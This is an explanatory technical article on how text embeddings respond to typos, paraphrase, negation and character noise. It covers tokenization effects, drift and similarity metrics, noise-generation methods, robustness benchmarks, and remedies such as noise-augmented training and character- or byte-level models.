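# How text embeddings respond to typos, paraphrase and other text changes, and how their robustness is measured

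## Text embeddings and what robustness asks of them

A text embedding is a vector, an ordered list of numbers, that a machine-learning model assigns to a text. Developers train these models to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings, so software can compare texts by arithmetic instead of by matching words. Search engines use embeddings to find documents, chatbots use them to fetch background material before answering, and analysts use them to sort large collections by topic. The text these systems receive contains misspellings and scanning errors, and two people rarely phrase the same question the same way. Robustness is the degree to which an embedding, or a result computed from it, stays the same when the wording changes but the meaning does not.

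### From a text to a vector

An embedding model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each token in a table. A transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, then revises these vectors over many layers. Each layer updates every token's vector with information from the other tokens, so the word "bank" gets a different vector beside "river" than beside "loan". Finally, pooling turns the token vectors into a single vector for the whole text.

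*EmbeddingGemma* (Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2025) describes a small Google model that works this way. Its 24 layers produce a vector of 768 numbers for each token. Mean pooling averages those vectors, and two linear projections (multiplications by a learned matrix) expand the average to 3,072 numbers and then reduce it to 768. Some other models skip the averaging and keep only the vector of the first or last token.

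Mean pooling gives each of N tokens a weight of 1/N (*Pooling and Semantic Shift*, 2026), so one altered token makes up a fifth of the average in a five-token sentence and less than a hundredth in a long paragraph. The effect on the embedding is larger than this share, because the altered token also changes its neighbours' vectors inside the transformer, and because a typo can break one word into several tokens.

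Software usually compares two embeddings u and v by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

A cosine similarity of 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction. From here on, drift means one minus the cosine similarity between the embeddings of a text and its altered version. For vectors of length one, the squared straight-line distance is exactly twice the drift, so distances reported in papers can be converted to cosine similarities and vice versa.

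In nearest-neighbour search, the software embeds every document in advance, embeds the query when it arrives, and returns the documents whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity with the query's. Clustering groups texts without a query. The common k-means algorithm places a chosen number of centre points among the vectors, assigns each text to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its texts' vectors, and repeats the last two steps until the groups settle. Both methods depend on how the distances between vectors compare, and hardly at all on the absolute position of any one vector.

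Most published scores for embedding models come from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), a standard collection of tests on unaltered text. *MTEB* (2022) describes eight types of task, including retrieval, classification, clustering and semantic textual similarity (STS). For clustering, the benchmark runs k-means and compares the groups with known categories, as summarized in *Balancing hierarchical representation and quantization* (2026). For STS, people rate how similar sentence pairs are in meaning, and a model's score is the Spearman correlation between those ratings and its cosine similarities. Because Spearman correlation compares only rankings, a model can give unrelated sentences a cosine similarity of 0.7 and still score well, as long as it gives related sentences higher values.

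### Robustness and sensitivity

Take the sentence "The horse is white" and three altered versions of it:

- a typo: "The hrose is white"
- a paraphrase: "The horse has a white coat"
- a negation: "The horse is not white"

The typo and the paraphrase are meaning-preserving transformations, since a reader would still judge the text to say the same thing. The negation is a meaning-changing one. Write f for the model, x for the text and T for a meaning-preserving transformation. Robustness then requires that f(T(x)) stay close to f(x), or in terms of cosine similarity:

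$$\cos\big(f(x),f(T(x))\big)\approx 1$$

The definition above is incomplete because, under it, a useless model can be perfectly robust. A model that gives every text the same vector c has zero drift under both the typo and the paraphrase, but it also gives c to the negation and to unrelated texts. Every search then ends in a tie among all documents, k-means has nothing to separate, and the STS correlation is undefined because every cosine equals 1.

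Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, studied the same problem in contrastive training, a method that pulls paired examples together and pushes random ones apart. They proved that, as the number of random examples grows, the training objective splits into two terms: alignment, which is smallest when paired examples receive identical vectors, and uniformity, which is smallest when vectors spread evenly over the sphere. The constant model gives the alignment term its best possible value and the uniformity term its worst. Uniformity is still weaker than what users of embeddings need, because it concerns random pairs, which almost never consist of a sentence and its negation. A model could spread its topics evenly over the sphere and still give each sentence the same vector as its negation.

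The missing requirement is sensitivity: the embedding should change when the meaning changes. Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, puts the two together. For a text x, let $G_{\text{inv}}(x)$ be a finite set of meaning-preserving variants and $G_{\text{sig}}(x)$ a finite set of meaning-changing ones, and let f produce vectors of length one. Then define

$$R_{\text{inv}}^2=\max_{x'\in G_{\text{inv}}(x)}\|f(x')-f(x)\|^2,\qquad R_{\text{sig}}^2=\min_{x'\in G_{\text{sig}}(x)}\|f(x')-f(x)\|^2$$

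and require $R_{\text{sig}}^2-R_{\text{inv}}^2>0$. In words, the nearest meaning-changing variant must lie farther away than the farthest meaning-preserving one. The constant model has zero for both quantities and fails. The condition also removes a vagueness in the first definition, which never says how close is close enough. Cosines run high in some models and low in others, so a fixed cut-off would mean different things for each. A comparison within one model avoids that.

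An ideal embedding would place "The hrose is white" almost exactly where the original is, because readers still recognise the misspelled word as "horse". The paraphrase would also be very near the original, despite sharing fewer words with it. The negation would be clearly farther away than either, but still closer than a sentence about interest rates, because it is also about the colour of a horse. How much closer depends on the task, since someone sorting sentences by topic wants the original and the negation in one group, while someone checking facts wants them well apart.

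Actual models often get this order wrong. In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, Cao (2025) compared the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase, which people had rated 0.96 for similarity on a scale from 0 to 1, and with a simple negation. Eight of nine embedding models gave the negation a higher cosine similarity than the paraphrase, and the ninth gave a tie. One model's values were 0.94 for the negation and 0.82 for the paraphrase. This example is weak because something that "may help" also may not. In a larger test, Cao negated sentences from a standard STS dataset and compared each negation with the sentence's original partner. Where people had rated the partners 0.8 or higher, the partner was closer than the negation in about 77% of cases. For partners rated between 0.6 and 0.8, the negation was closer in about half.

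Optimizing a model heavily for one requirement can make it worse at the other. The clearest evidence comes from image classifiers. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) showed that these networks are too sensitive to irrelevant changes and too insensitive to relevant ones. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) reports that when developers hardened classifiers of handwritten digits against small pixel changes, an attacker could alter what an image showed without changing the classifier's answer. These classifiers had become somewhat more like the constant model, and a benchmark that tests only meaning-preserving changes would score that as an improvement.

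### What can stay stable, and how to count it

Whether a text change alters a task result depends on both how far the vector moves and how close the competing similarities are. Suppose the query is "The horse is white" and the top two documents have cosine similarities of 0.80 and 0.79 with it. A tiny movement of the query vector can swap them. If the second document's similarity is 0.40 instead, a much larger movement leaves the order unchanged. Koomullil gives the exact bound for vectors of length one: when the query vector moves by a distance R, its similarity to any document changes by at most R. A decision based on a similarity threshold therefore stays the same if the original similarity is more than R from the threshold, and two documents keep their order if their original similarities differ by more than 2R.

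That guarantee holds in only one direction, and it is loose on real queries. Koomullil tested two models on 209 short questions and found that the ten best documents changed for 81–85% of query–paraphrase pairs. The bound poorly predicted which pairs would change.

Embeddings can also drift without any loss of performance. If a transformation rotated every vector in a collection in the same way, every text would drift, perhaps a long way, but the cosines among the altered texts would stay the same, and so would the clusters and the STS score. Drift therefore cannot be used to measure lost performance, particularly in tests that alter every text at once. The same rotation would ruin a search if it applied only to the query and not to the documents.

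Whether to use average or worst-case drift depends on what the system has to withstand. Suppose nine of ten variants of the horse sentence have a drift of 0.02 and the tenth has a drift of 0.30. The average drift is 0.048, which looks small, but the worst case is 0.30. An operator who expects ordinary, scattered typos can reasonably use the average. Anyone who has to promise that no variant will break the system, or who expects an opponent to look for one that does, needs the maximum. The worst case depends on the stated set of variants, and adding more can only leave it unchanged or make it worse, while the average can rise or fall.

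Koomullil's condition is a worst-case one, and this colours its results. A language model wrote 25 paraphrases and 15 meaning-changing edits for each short question, and three other models, not people, checked them. The condition held for 30% of questions with one embedding model and 20% with the other. That does not mean that a typical paraphrase lies farther away than a typical negation, because the test sets the farthest of 25 paraphrases against the nearest of 15 edits. The content of the sets matters at least as much as the model:

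| Texts | Meaning-preserving variants | Meaning-changing variants | Condition holds (text-embedding-3-large) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short questions | All kinds | All kinds | 30% |
| Short questions | Case, spacing and punctuation only | A different name or entity | 97% |
| Short questions | Free paraphrases | One changed attribute, such as a date | 45% |
| Paragraphs of about 110 tokens | All kinds | All kinds | 100% |

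Koomullil attributes the weak results on short questions to surface form, since a negation changes a word or two while a free paraphrase may replace most of the sentence. This explanation fits how pooling works. The perfect result on paragraphs comes from only 64 texts in a single dataset, and the study is a preprint by a single author at a company, so the contrast between short and long texts is better established than the exact percentages.

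Robustness is also separate from accuracy on clean text. *PTEB* (Frank and Afli, 2025) used a language model to paraphrase the sentences of nine English STS datasets six times, and averaged the scores of each of five embedding models. The score of the largest model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, fell from 84.9 to 79.9, while EmbeddingGemma's fell only from 69.3 to 67.6. EmbeddingGemma is more robust by the size of the drop, but Qwen3-Embedding-8B is the better choice for paraphrased text because it still scores 12 points higher there. A robustness figure reported without the clean score can therefore be as misleading as a clean score reported alone.

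Transforming the text can also change model rankings. When Frank and Afli (2026) extended the method to eight kinds of transformation in *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)*, the model that ranked first on the original English data fell to fourth. In *SAGE*, Goel, Lee and Ramchandran (2025) compared five embedding models and four older word-matching measures. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small had the best clustering score, 0.483, but the worst robustness score, 0.011. These scores come from different tests on different texts, so they do not by themselves show that better clustering reduces robustness.

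### When a transformation preserves only part of the meaning

Many transformations fall between preserving the meaning and changing it, a case the discussion so far has left out. "Nice white horse, that" keeps the fact but changes the tone. A summary keeps the main point but drops details, so whether it still means the same thing depends on whether the reader needs those details. The STS rating scale, as Cao rescales it, covers such cases: 1 for full equivalence, 0.8 when only unimportant details differ, 0.6 when important information differs or is missing, and so on down to 0 for different topics. Choosing between 0.8 and 0.6 requires judging which information is important, and careful readers can disagree about that.

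Benchmarks differ on how an embedding should respond to a summary. In Goel and colleagues' robustness test, a document should be most similar to a copy with superficial changes, less similar to its summary, and least similar to a copy with altered meaning. HTEB counts summaries and changes of style among the transformations that a robust model should withstand. Its human raters scored how well each transformation was carried out while keeping the core meaning, giving summaries an average of 3.87 out of 5, changes of style 3.95 and paraphrases 4.07, all above the benchmark's threshold of 3. An embedding that moved moderately under summarisation could therefore meet Goel and colleagues' standard but lose points on HTEB.

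Frank and Afli tested one embedding model and found that drift was only weakly related to human ratings of how well a text kept its meaning. For most transformations, the correlation was about −0.2. This may be partly because the ratings cluster near the top of the scale, which leaves little variation to explain. Even so, the embeddings of texts that people judged faithful often moved a good deal. A summary or a restyled version should therefore lie farther from the original than a copy with a typo does, but nearer than a version that contradicts it, so zero drift is the wrong target for these changes.

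## How character noise changes an embedding

Character noise means changes to letters, case or symbols, such as typos and scanning errors. It usually preserves meaning, but a model's input is made of tokens, so one wrong letter can replace a familiar token with several unfamiliar ones.

### Generating noise and setting its strength

Texts with both their original errors and a corrected version are rare, so most researchers use a program to add errors to clean text. They choose the kind of edit and how often to apply it. Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, set a probability ε that each character changes. Peters and Martins (2024), in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, chose a share of the words and made one edit in each. Other programs shuffle letters inside words, as in *See the Text* (2025), or replace letters with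 look-alikes from other alphabets, as Pedashenko, Kushnareva and colleagues did in *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts* (2025).

| Noise | Example | What sets its strength |
|---|---|---|
| Random substitution | horse → hoqse | Probability per character (0 to 0.5 in Tao and colleagues) |
| Insertion, deletion or doubling | horse → horxse, hrse, horrse | Probability per character, or share of words (10–100% in Peters and Martins) |
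| Swap of adjacent letters | horse → hrose | Share of words |
| Shuffled letters | horse → hsore | Length of the shuffled run (2, 3 or 5) and a probability (50% in *See the Text*) |
| Neighbouring key | horse → hirse | Share of words or characters, plus a keyboard layout |
| Dictionary of common misspellings | receive → recieve | Share of listed words replaced |
| Simulated scanning error | modern → modem | Probability per character, plus a list of confusable shapes |
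| Change of case | horse → hoRSe | Share of letters flipped, or the whole text |
| Look-alike character | Latin "o" → Cyrillic "о" | Probability per letter (0.2 in Pedashenko and colleagues) |

The unit matters as much as the number. If each character changes with probability ε, a word of L letters has at least one error with probability

$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^L$$

If each character is changed with probability ε = 0.1, a five-letter word has a 41% chance of containing at least one changed character. "10% noise" therefore damages about four in ten five-letter words under a per-character rule, compared with one in ten under a per-word rule.

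The effect also depends on the kind of edit. Peters and Martins damaged increasing numbers of words and fitted a straight line to the decline in COMET, an automatic score of translation quality. For NLLB, a multilingual translation model, the line implies that an error in every English word would lower the score for translation into French by 3.6 points if the errors were doubled letters, 21.8 if they were swapped letters and 25.1 if they were neighbouring-key errors. These figures do not carry over to embeddings, but they show that a noise rate means little unless the kind of edit is also given.

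Ordinary writing contains far less noise than most tests apply. Peters and Martins cite an estimate that 2.18% of the English words in a collection of Reddit posts are misspelled. In a dataset drawn mainly from Twitter, 6.9% of the English words are noisy. For five-letter words, these shares correspond to per-character rates of about 0.4% and 1.4%, so a test at ε = 0.1 uses a rate roughly 7 to 23 times as high. That rate is still useful for stress testing, and text from a bad scan can come closer to it than social media posts do.

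Natural errors also have patterns that random ones lack. People repeat the same mistakes, and Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) note in *TokSuite* that "teh" may appear often enough in web text for a tokenizer built from that text to keep it as a single token. Other errors depend on the keyboard, as when someone typing Turkish on an English one writes "s" for "ş". Altıntaş and colleagues had native speakers curate variants of this kind by hand, which makes the noise more realistic but keeps the test set small, at about 5,000 items in five languages. Peters and Martins report that earlier studies reached contradictory conclusions about whether training on synthetic noise helps with natural noise.

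### A shared catalogue of edits

Research groups usually write their own noise programs, so robustness scores for "typos" in two papers may be based on different edits. In *perturber*, Tran (2026) tries to fix this with a software catalogue of 68 named perturbations in 11 families. One family is a control that returns the text unchanged. The others cover word-level edits, character edits, layout, equivalent conventions such as date formats, padding at the ends of a text, the structure of data schemas, added framing, paraphrase, reordered reasoning and hidden instructions.

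Most character noise falls into two of these families. The word-level family includes typos, dropped apostrophes, stretched words ("sooo"), merged and split words, and confusable pairs such as "their" and "there". The character family includes random case, full capitals, added or removed accents, missing vowels, digits in place of letters ("h0rse"), look-alike characters and invisible zero-width spaces.

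Each call to the software applies one perturbation and takes a text, the perturbation's name, its parameters and a random seed. The same inputs always produce the same output, except in rewrites that call a language model. Researchers who chain calls to make several edits have to report the order, because it can change the result. Capitalising each word of "hello world" and then merging the words gives "HelloWorld", while merging first gives "Helloworld".

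Shared definitions let two groups confirm that they applied the same edit, but they must also agree on its strength and on the texts, and they need some evidence that the edit preserves meaning. Tran's evidence for this is thin because it comes from a language model's classification of 313 pairs of original and altered texts, all derived from six inputs. The model classified every layout edit as preserving meaning, along with 74% of word-level edits and a smaller share of character edits. The average across all families of edits meant to preserve meaning was 67%, compared with 15% for edits that deliberately change the content.

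Tran attributes the low character score to the design, since these edits disturb the surface heavily while a human reader still recovers the meaning. Another possible explanation is that the judge, which also works on tokens, failed to read some of the altered words. Human raters could settle the question. An embedding model could not serve as the judge in a test of embeddings, because a low similarity might mean either that the meaning changed or that the embedding was fragile.

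### Following one typo into the vector

A subword tokenizer has a fixed vocabulary of common words and word pieces. WordPiece, the type used by the BERT language model, splits a word by taking the longest vocabulary entry that matches its beginning, then the longest entry that continues it, and so on to the end. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (Sperduti and Moreo, 2025) lists the exact tokens for clean and scrambled versions of a sentence that ends "because they build trust". The word "trust" is a convenient example because its scrambled form is an ordinary typo with two adjacent letters swapped.

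1. **The clean word.** The tokenizer, built from English Wikipedia with 30,522 entries, has "trust" as a single entry. The model looks up one starting vector, which training has shaped through every occurrence of the word.
2. **The misspelled word.** "Trsut" becomes "t" followed by "##rsut", where the two hash signs mark a piece that continues a word.
3. **The new starting vectors.** A model trained on clean text now has two starting vectors, and neither stands for trust. The vector for "t" reflects all the other places where a lone "t" occurred.
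4. **The changed context.** In the transformer's layers, the tokens for "they" and "build" take in information from the two pieces instead of from "trust", so their vectors change as well.
5. **The pooled vector.** The average now contains two unfamiliar vectors in place of one familiar one, along with the altered neighbours.

The split in step 2 is more favourable than most models would get. Sperduti and Moreo produced it with a second tokenizer, built from a copy of Wikipedia in which they had alphabetized the inner letters of longer words, so "trust" always appeared as "trsut". Clean text would rarely, if ever, contain that string, so a tokenizer built from it would probably cut the string into even smaller pieces. Peters and Martins found that with ordinary tokenizers, when every English word contained a neighbouring-key error, the average number of tokens per word rose from 1.24 to 2.23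 for GPT-3.5 and from 1.25 to 2.71 for a small translation model.

Some typos don't split a word into smaller tokens. In one of Tran's examples, "off" replaces "of" in a question, and the question still has 20 tokens. The model receives a familiar token with the wrong meaning, and nothing in the token sequence marks it as an error.

Mean pooling dilutes a typo in a long text, but the typo changes more than one term of the average. Let p be the average of the N token vectors in the clean text and h the vector of the word that the typo hits. Let g₁ to gₘ be the vectors of the m pieces that replace it, and δᵢ the shift in each other token's vector. The new average p′ then differs from the old one by

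$$p'-p=\frac{1}{N+m-1}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{m}(g_k-p)-(h-p)+\sum_i\delta_i\right]$$

The terms in brackets are the effect of the new pieces, the loss of the old word and the shifts in its neighbours. The fraction in front dilutes their combined effect. The pieces "t" and "##rsut" make up two thirds of the new average in the two-word text "build trust", but only 12% in Sperduti and Moreo's full sentence, which has 16 tokens when clean. The neighbours' shifts also tend to be smaller in a long text, because each token takes in information from many other words. This is one reason why typos affect search queries more than documents.

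Longer documents are less affected by errors only if the number of errors stays fixed. If a scanner misreads one character in fifty, a document ten times as long has about ten times as many errors, so the damaged share of the average stays roughly the same.

Changing the case of letters affects an embedding in the same way as a typo, but only if the tokenizer distinguishes capitals from small letters. Many BERT models are "uncased", so their tokenizers convert text to lower case before splitting it, and "TRUST" and "trust" give identical tokens and no drift. A tokenizer that keeps case may have an entry for "trust" but none for "tRUst", which it then splits into pieces as it would a typo. Lower-casing also removes some useful distinctions, such as the one between "US" and "us".

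Lower-casing does not remove look-alike characters. A Cyrillic "а" looks the same as a Latin "a" but has a different code, so "trаde" with a Cyrillic letter is a different string from "trade". *Data interference* (2025) explains that Unicode defines normalization procedures that convert some equivalent characters to a common form. For example, they can combine a plain "e" and a separate accent into a single "é". Their compatibility forms also convert the wide Latin letters used in East Asian typesetting to ordinary ones. Normalization does not change Cyrillic "а", because Unicode treats it as a different letter, so detecting it requires a separate table of look-alikes.

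Pedashenko and colleagues estimated how such substitutions change the intrinsic dimension of a text's token vectors in three models. Intrinsic dimension is roughly the number of independent directions in which the vectors vary. Replacing each letter with a look-alike at a probability of 0.2 lowered the median from 9.1 to 7.9 in RoBERTa but raised it from 8.1 to 9.8 in Qwen. Shuffling the inner letters of words left RoBERTa's value almost unchanged but raised Gemma's from 8.7 to 11.2. These figures describe how token vectors are spread out, not how far a pooled embedding moves. The models differ in both architecture and tokenizer, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two.

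### How quickly scores fall as noise increases

Tao and colleagues, three researchers at Amazon, published the most detailed test of the tokenization explanation in August 2026. They took nine sentence-embedding models with 23 to 335 million parameters, built on four kinds of network, and damaged the input at 13 levels of ε from 0 to 0.5. Their main measure was the STS score, so the curves show lost performance, not drift. For each model they fitted

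$$\frac{\rho(\varepsilon)}{\rho(0)}=Ae^{-k\varepsilon}+(1-A)$$

where ρ(ε) is the score at noise level ε and k is the decay rate. A came out at about 1 for all nine models, which leaves a simple exponential decline. A higher k means a faster fall.

They compared character noise with word dropout, which deletes each word with probability ε:

| Measure, nine embedding models | Word dropout | Random character substitution |
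|---|---|---|
| Decay rate k | 1.41–1.57 | 5.68–8.70 |
| Share of clean STS score left at ε = 0.1 | 87–89% | 51–63% |
| Share of clean search score left at ε = 0.1 (noise in queries only) | 92–97% | 56–77% |
| Average spread between models' curves | 2.2% | 14.2% |

The nine models responded almost identically to word dropout but differed noticeably under character noise. They also differed under more realistic noise, with a spread (the standard deviation across models divided by their mean, averaged over the noise levels) of 11.4% for neighbouring-key errors and 10.2% for simulated scanning errors.

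Tao and colleagues attribute this to tokenization. They counted the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the clean token sequence into the noisy one. At ε = 0.1, character noise required 6 to 10 times as many changes as word dropout.

That comparison makes a single typo look worse than it is. At ε = 0.1, word dropout removes a tenth of the words, while character noise damages about 41% of five-letter words. Per edit, the gap is much smaller. Changing one character altered 2.7 to 3.7 tokens, and deleting one word altered 1.0 to 1.7. As a rough correction, a decay rate of k = 1.5 implies that deleting 41% of the words would leave about 54% of the STS score, within the 51–63% range for character noise. By this estimate, a random wrong letter in a word harms the embedding about as much as deleting the word. This is compatible with Tao and colleagues' finding that, for the same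 amount of change in the token sequence, a word edit moved the embedding about three times as far as a character edit.

The nine models differ more under character noise than under word dropout, even when both lower scores by about the same amount. At 30% word dropout, the models kept 63–65% of their scores, within two points of each other. At 10% character noise, they had lost about as much but were twelve points apart.

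As a rough estimate, the fitted curves imply that the STS score would fall by 2–4% at the misspelling rate of the Reddit posts and by 8–12% at the Twitter rate. The true losses may well be smaller, because the simple exponential overestimates the loss at ε = 0.1. A decay rate of 8.70 implies that 42% of the score would be left at that level, but none of the nine models fell below 51%.

### Does the tokenizer explain the differences between models?

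The strongest evidence that subword tokenization makes embeddings sensitive to character noise comes from CANINE. It takes single characters as input, so a wrong letter changes one token and leaves the rest of the word intact. Tao and colleagues trained CANINE and three subword models with the same contrastive recipe. At ε = 0.1, CANINE kept 70% of its clean STS score under character noise, while the subword models kept 49–55%. Under word dropout, all four kept 85–90%. CANINE differs from the other models in more than its input, so tokenization may not explain the whole gap, but a model that was more robust in general should also have done better under word dropout.

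In a further experiment, Tao and colleagues kept the share of damaged characters constant but grouped the damage into longer runs, which affected fewer words and changed the token sequence less. As the runs grew from 1 character to 12, the spread between the models fell from 14.3% to 5.6%.

The evidence from existing models is less clear. The spread fell to 8.6% among models that share BERT's WordPiece tokenizer and to 5.6% among those with the MiniLM tokenizer. But models from the same family also tend to have similar training and architecture, so some of that agreement would be expected even with different tokenizers. Among models built on BERT, decay rates still ranged from 7.21 to 8.70, about half the full range.

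GTR-T5 fits this account badly. Its SentencePiece tokenizer had the largest token changes of any that Tao and colleagues measured, so the model should have been among the most fragile if broken tokens alone determined the damage. Instead, it had the lowest decay rate of the nine models, 5.68. The tokenizer seems to determine how a typo changes the network's input, and training seems to determine how much that change affects the embedding.

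Training also explains why the models' decay rates are so similar under word dropout. Tao and colleagues measured eight encoders, pretrained in six different ways, before any sentence-level training. The encoders' decay rates under word dropout ranged from 2.1 to 9.7. After the same contrastive training on 50,000 sentence pairs, all eight fell between 1.41 and 1.57, the same range as the nine finished models. Under character noise, the spread fell only from 29.7% to 13.0%.

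Tao and colleagues conclude that the training objective, not the architecture, puts models on a common curve. Results from the eight encoders support this well, but E5-Mistral, an embedding model with 7 billion parameters, did not follow the curve. Tao and colleagues explain that it was never trained with the sentence-level objective, yet their own list of models describes its training as contrastive. If the list is right, contrastive training does not always produce the common curve. The discrepancy matters because E5-Mistral was the only large embedding model in the study and the only one built on a decoder, the type of network used in chatbots.

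Decoder models that generate text showed the same split, but it was milder. Tao and colleagues measured how noise changed the next-token probabilities predicted by 18 of these models, which had 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The spread between models was 2.0% under word dropout and 4.8% under character noise. All the tests were in English.

### Training on damaged text

If a misspelled word is harmful because its tokens are unfamiliar, a model should be able to learn those tokens. To test an extreme version of this idea, Sperduti and Moreo alphabetically sorted the inner letters of every word of four or more letters in Wikipedia text, so that "embedding" became "ebddeimng", and trained small BERT models from scratch on the result.

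Sorting the letters destroys some information, since words like "form" and "from" become identical. But in the British National Corpus, a large sample of English, only 1,372 of about 1.1 million distinct words collided with another. Context usually shows which word was meant, and an ordinary BERT model chose the right candidate in 96.6% of 2.5 million sentences.

After 500,000 training steps, the model trained on scrambled text scored 0.675 on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, and a model trained on clean text scored 0.712. The scrambled-text model reached 0.709 after two million steps. Comparing that later score with the clean-text model's 0.712 favours the scrambled-text model, which trained for four times as many steps, but it shows that scrambled spelling preserves nearly all the information needed to train the model.

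Real typos are harder to learn. In this experiment "trust" always became "trsut", so the model only had to learn one new spelling. People misspell "trust" in dozens of ways, each with its own tokens, and most of these misspellings will be rare in any training set.

Tao and colleagues tried noise-augmented training, the more practical version. They trained two BERT models with the same contrastive method, but for one they replaced half of the paired examples with a clean sentence and a noisy copy of it, so that training pulled the two vectors together. The decay rate under character noise fell from 8.4 to 6.2, and the share of the STS score left at ε = 0.1 rose from 52% to 59%. A mixture of character, word and keyboard noise lowered the decay rate to 5.8 and kept the model's robustness to missing words.

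The gain is useful but modest. After noise training, the model was still within the 51–63% range of the nine finished models and well below CANINE's 70%. Training on sentence pairs made a much bigger difference. BERT and RoBERTa models without this training had decay rates between 12.9 and 28.8 under character noise.

The effect of noise training on clean text is less certain. Tao and colleagues mention "a small cost to clean performance" for the noise-trained embedding model, but their introduction says that noise training preserves clean performance. They also describe clean accuracy as essentially unchanged in their experiments with text-generating models, although some of the models lost accuracy. With heavy noise (ε = 0.3), noise training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy at classifying the sentiment of film reviews from 55% to 74%, with no loss on clean reviews. But the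 same model's accuracy at sorting clean news stories fell from 76% to 72%, and a smaller model lost three points on clean reviews.

### Characters and bytes instead of subwords

A more direct remedy is to stop using subword tokens. A character-level model processes text one letter at a time. A byte-level model processes the numerical codes computers use to store text, usually one byte per English letter and two or more per character in many other scripts. Both use a small, fixed set of units, so they never break a word into unfamiliar pieces.

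*TokSuite* isolates the effect of the tokenizer better than any comparison of finished models can. Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 text-generating models with the same architecture, data sources, number of training steps and starting values, changing only the tokenizer. They then asked the models simple questions in clean and altered forms. The byte-level model, which used ByT5's tokenizer, was among the most robust, even though its vocabulary has only 259 entries. The model using TokenMonster, a subword tokenizer that looks ahead before splitting text, also did much better than those using standard methods. All 14 models had trouble with unusual Unicode formatting and technical notation.

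Splitting text into characters or bytes instead of subwords makes the input longer. Sperduti and Moreo's example sentence has 16 subword tokens but 94 characters, counting spaces. A standard transformer computes interactions between all pairs of tokens, so about six times as many tokens means about 35 times as many interactions. The same number of training tokens also covers less text. Altıntaş and colleagues trained each model on 100 billion tokens, which amounted to about 100 gigabytes of text for the byte-level model and 471 gigabytes for the one with Gemma's tokenizer. An embedding model has to process every document in a collection, so the extra computation is a serious drawback for large collections.

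Subword models can also become much more robust while keeping their subword tokens. Peters and Martins compared translation systems that scored within about a point of each other on clean English–French text. Based on their fitted lines, a neighbouring-key error in every word would lower the score of a small model trained on one language pair by 73 points, NLLB's by 25 and GPT-3.5's by 8. Size alone does not explain the difference, because two multilingual models of about 1.2 billion parameters each responded very differently, and one did nearly as badly as the small model. Peters and Martins do not know which part of the training is responsible. They also describe the older evidence for character- and byte-level models as mixed.

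*Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) keeps the ordinary subword tokens but builds each token's starting vector from its bytes, so that tokens with similar spellings start out close together. In a test on 110 pairs of clean and misspelled prompts, this raised the average cosine similarity between the model's final internal vectors from 0.857 to 0.879, which reduced drift (1 minus the similarity) by about 15%. The improvement was small because typos still split words into the same tokens as they did with ordinary starting vectors.

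*See the Text* feeds the model images of the text, so that a misspelled word still looks much like the correct one. Similarities under character noise stayed higher than with text tokens, but before special training, reading from images lowered scores on clean text. One model with 7 billion parameters scored 53.5 on a set of trivia questions shown as images, against 58.9 for the same questions as text. After training, it scored 59.7 on the images.

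The main evidence for using character-level input in embedding models is Tao and colleagues' experiment with CANINE. They report what share of its clean score CANINE kept under noise, but not the clean score itself, so the result does not yet justify replacing a good subword model.

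## Measuring displacement, neighbour changes and lost performance

Researchers measure the effect of a typo or a paraphrase by how far the vector moves, which texts become its nearest neighbours, and how much a task score falls. The earlier measures in this list are easier to make but further from anything a user would notice. Measuring movement requires only a model and pairs of original and altered texts. Finding neighbours also requires a collection to search, and most task scores require people to have marked the right answers.

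### Mean drift

For N texts and a transformation T, mean drift is

$$\bar D=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[1-\cos\big(f(x_i),f(T(x_i))\big)\Big]$$

Many papers instead report the mean cosine similarity, which is one minus this value. Heydari, Abbasi and colleagues (*CDAE*, 2026) computed it for 3,000 English sentences. They replaced, deleted or masked between 10% and 90% of the content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) and gave every model the same altered sentences.

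Models with similar mean drift can differ widely in how often an altered sentence remains closest to its own original. With 90% of the content words replaced by synonyms, the mean cosine was 0.79 for BERT and 0.81 for SimCSE, a sentence-embedding model trained contrastively, so mean drift was 0.21 and 0.19. Heydari and colleagues found that the altered sentence was still closest to its original 84% of the time with SimCSE but only 46% of the time with BERT.

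Mean drift is misleading in this case because it doesn't measure how close the competing sentences are. Zero drift is also not always the right target, because, as *Making Sentence Embeddings Robust to User-Generated Content* (2024) points out, embeddings naturally reflect syntax and formality as well as meaning.

### Comparing drift across models

Raw drift is especially misleading when models use different ranges of cosine similarity. Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, compared six widely used models on 1,379 sentence pairs rated by people:

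| Model | Spearman correlation with human ratings | Pairs with a cosine of 0.8 or more |
|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet | 0.813 | 17.5% |
| paraphrase-mpnet | 0.861 | 26.1% |
| all-MiniLM | 0.819 | 26.9% |
| bge-base | 0.859 | 41.8% |
| e5-base | 0.864 | 82.6% |
| gte-base | 0.854 | 84.5% |

People rated 24.5% of the pairs 0.8 or higher. The models ranked the pairs about equally well, but the same cosine corresponded to very different human ratings. Pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average human rating of 0.70–0.76 for the first three models and only about 0.2 for the last two. A drift of 0.2 is therefore about the distance between closely related sentences in all-mpnet, but between barely related ones in e5-base.

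Training choices help set the range of a model's cosines. E5 was trained with a contrastive temperature of 0.01, and the training objective divides every cosine by that temperature. Dividing by such a small number magnifies small differences, so the model can tell pairs apart without spreading their cosines widely.

A simple correction is to divide the drift by the typical distance between unrelated texts. If $\bar c$ is the average cosine between random pairs of texts, then

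$$D_{\text{norm}}=\frac{\bar D}{1-\bar c}$$

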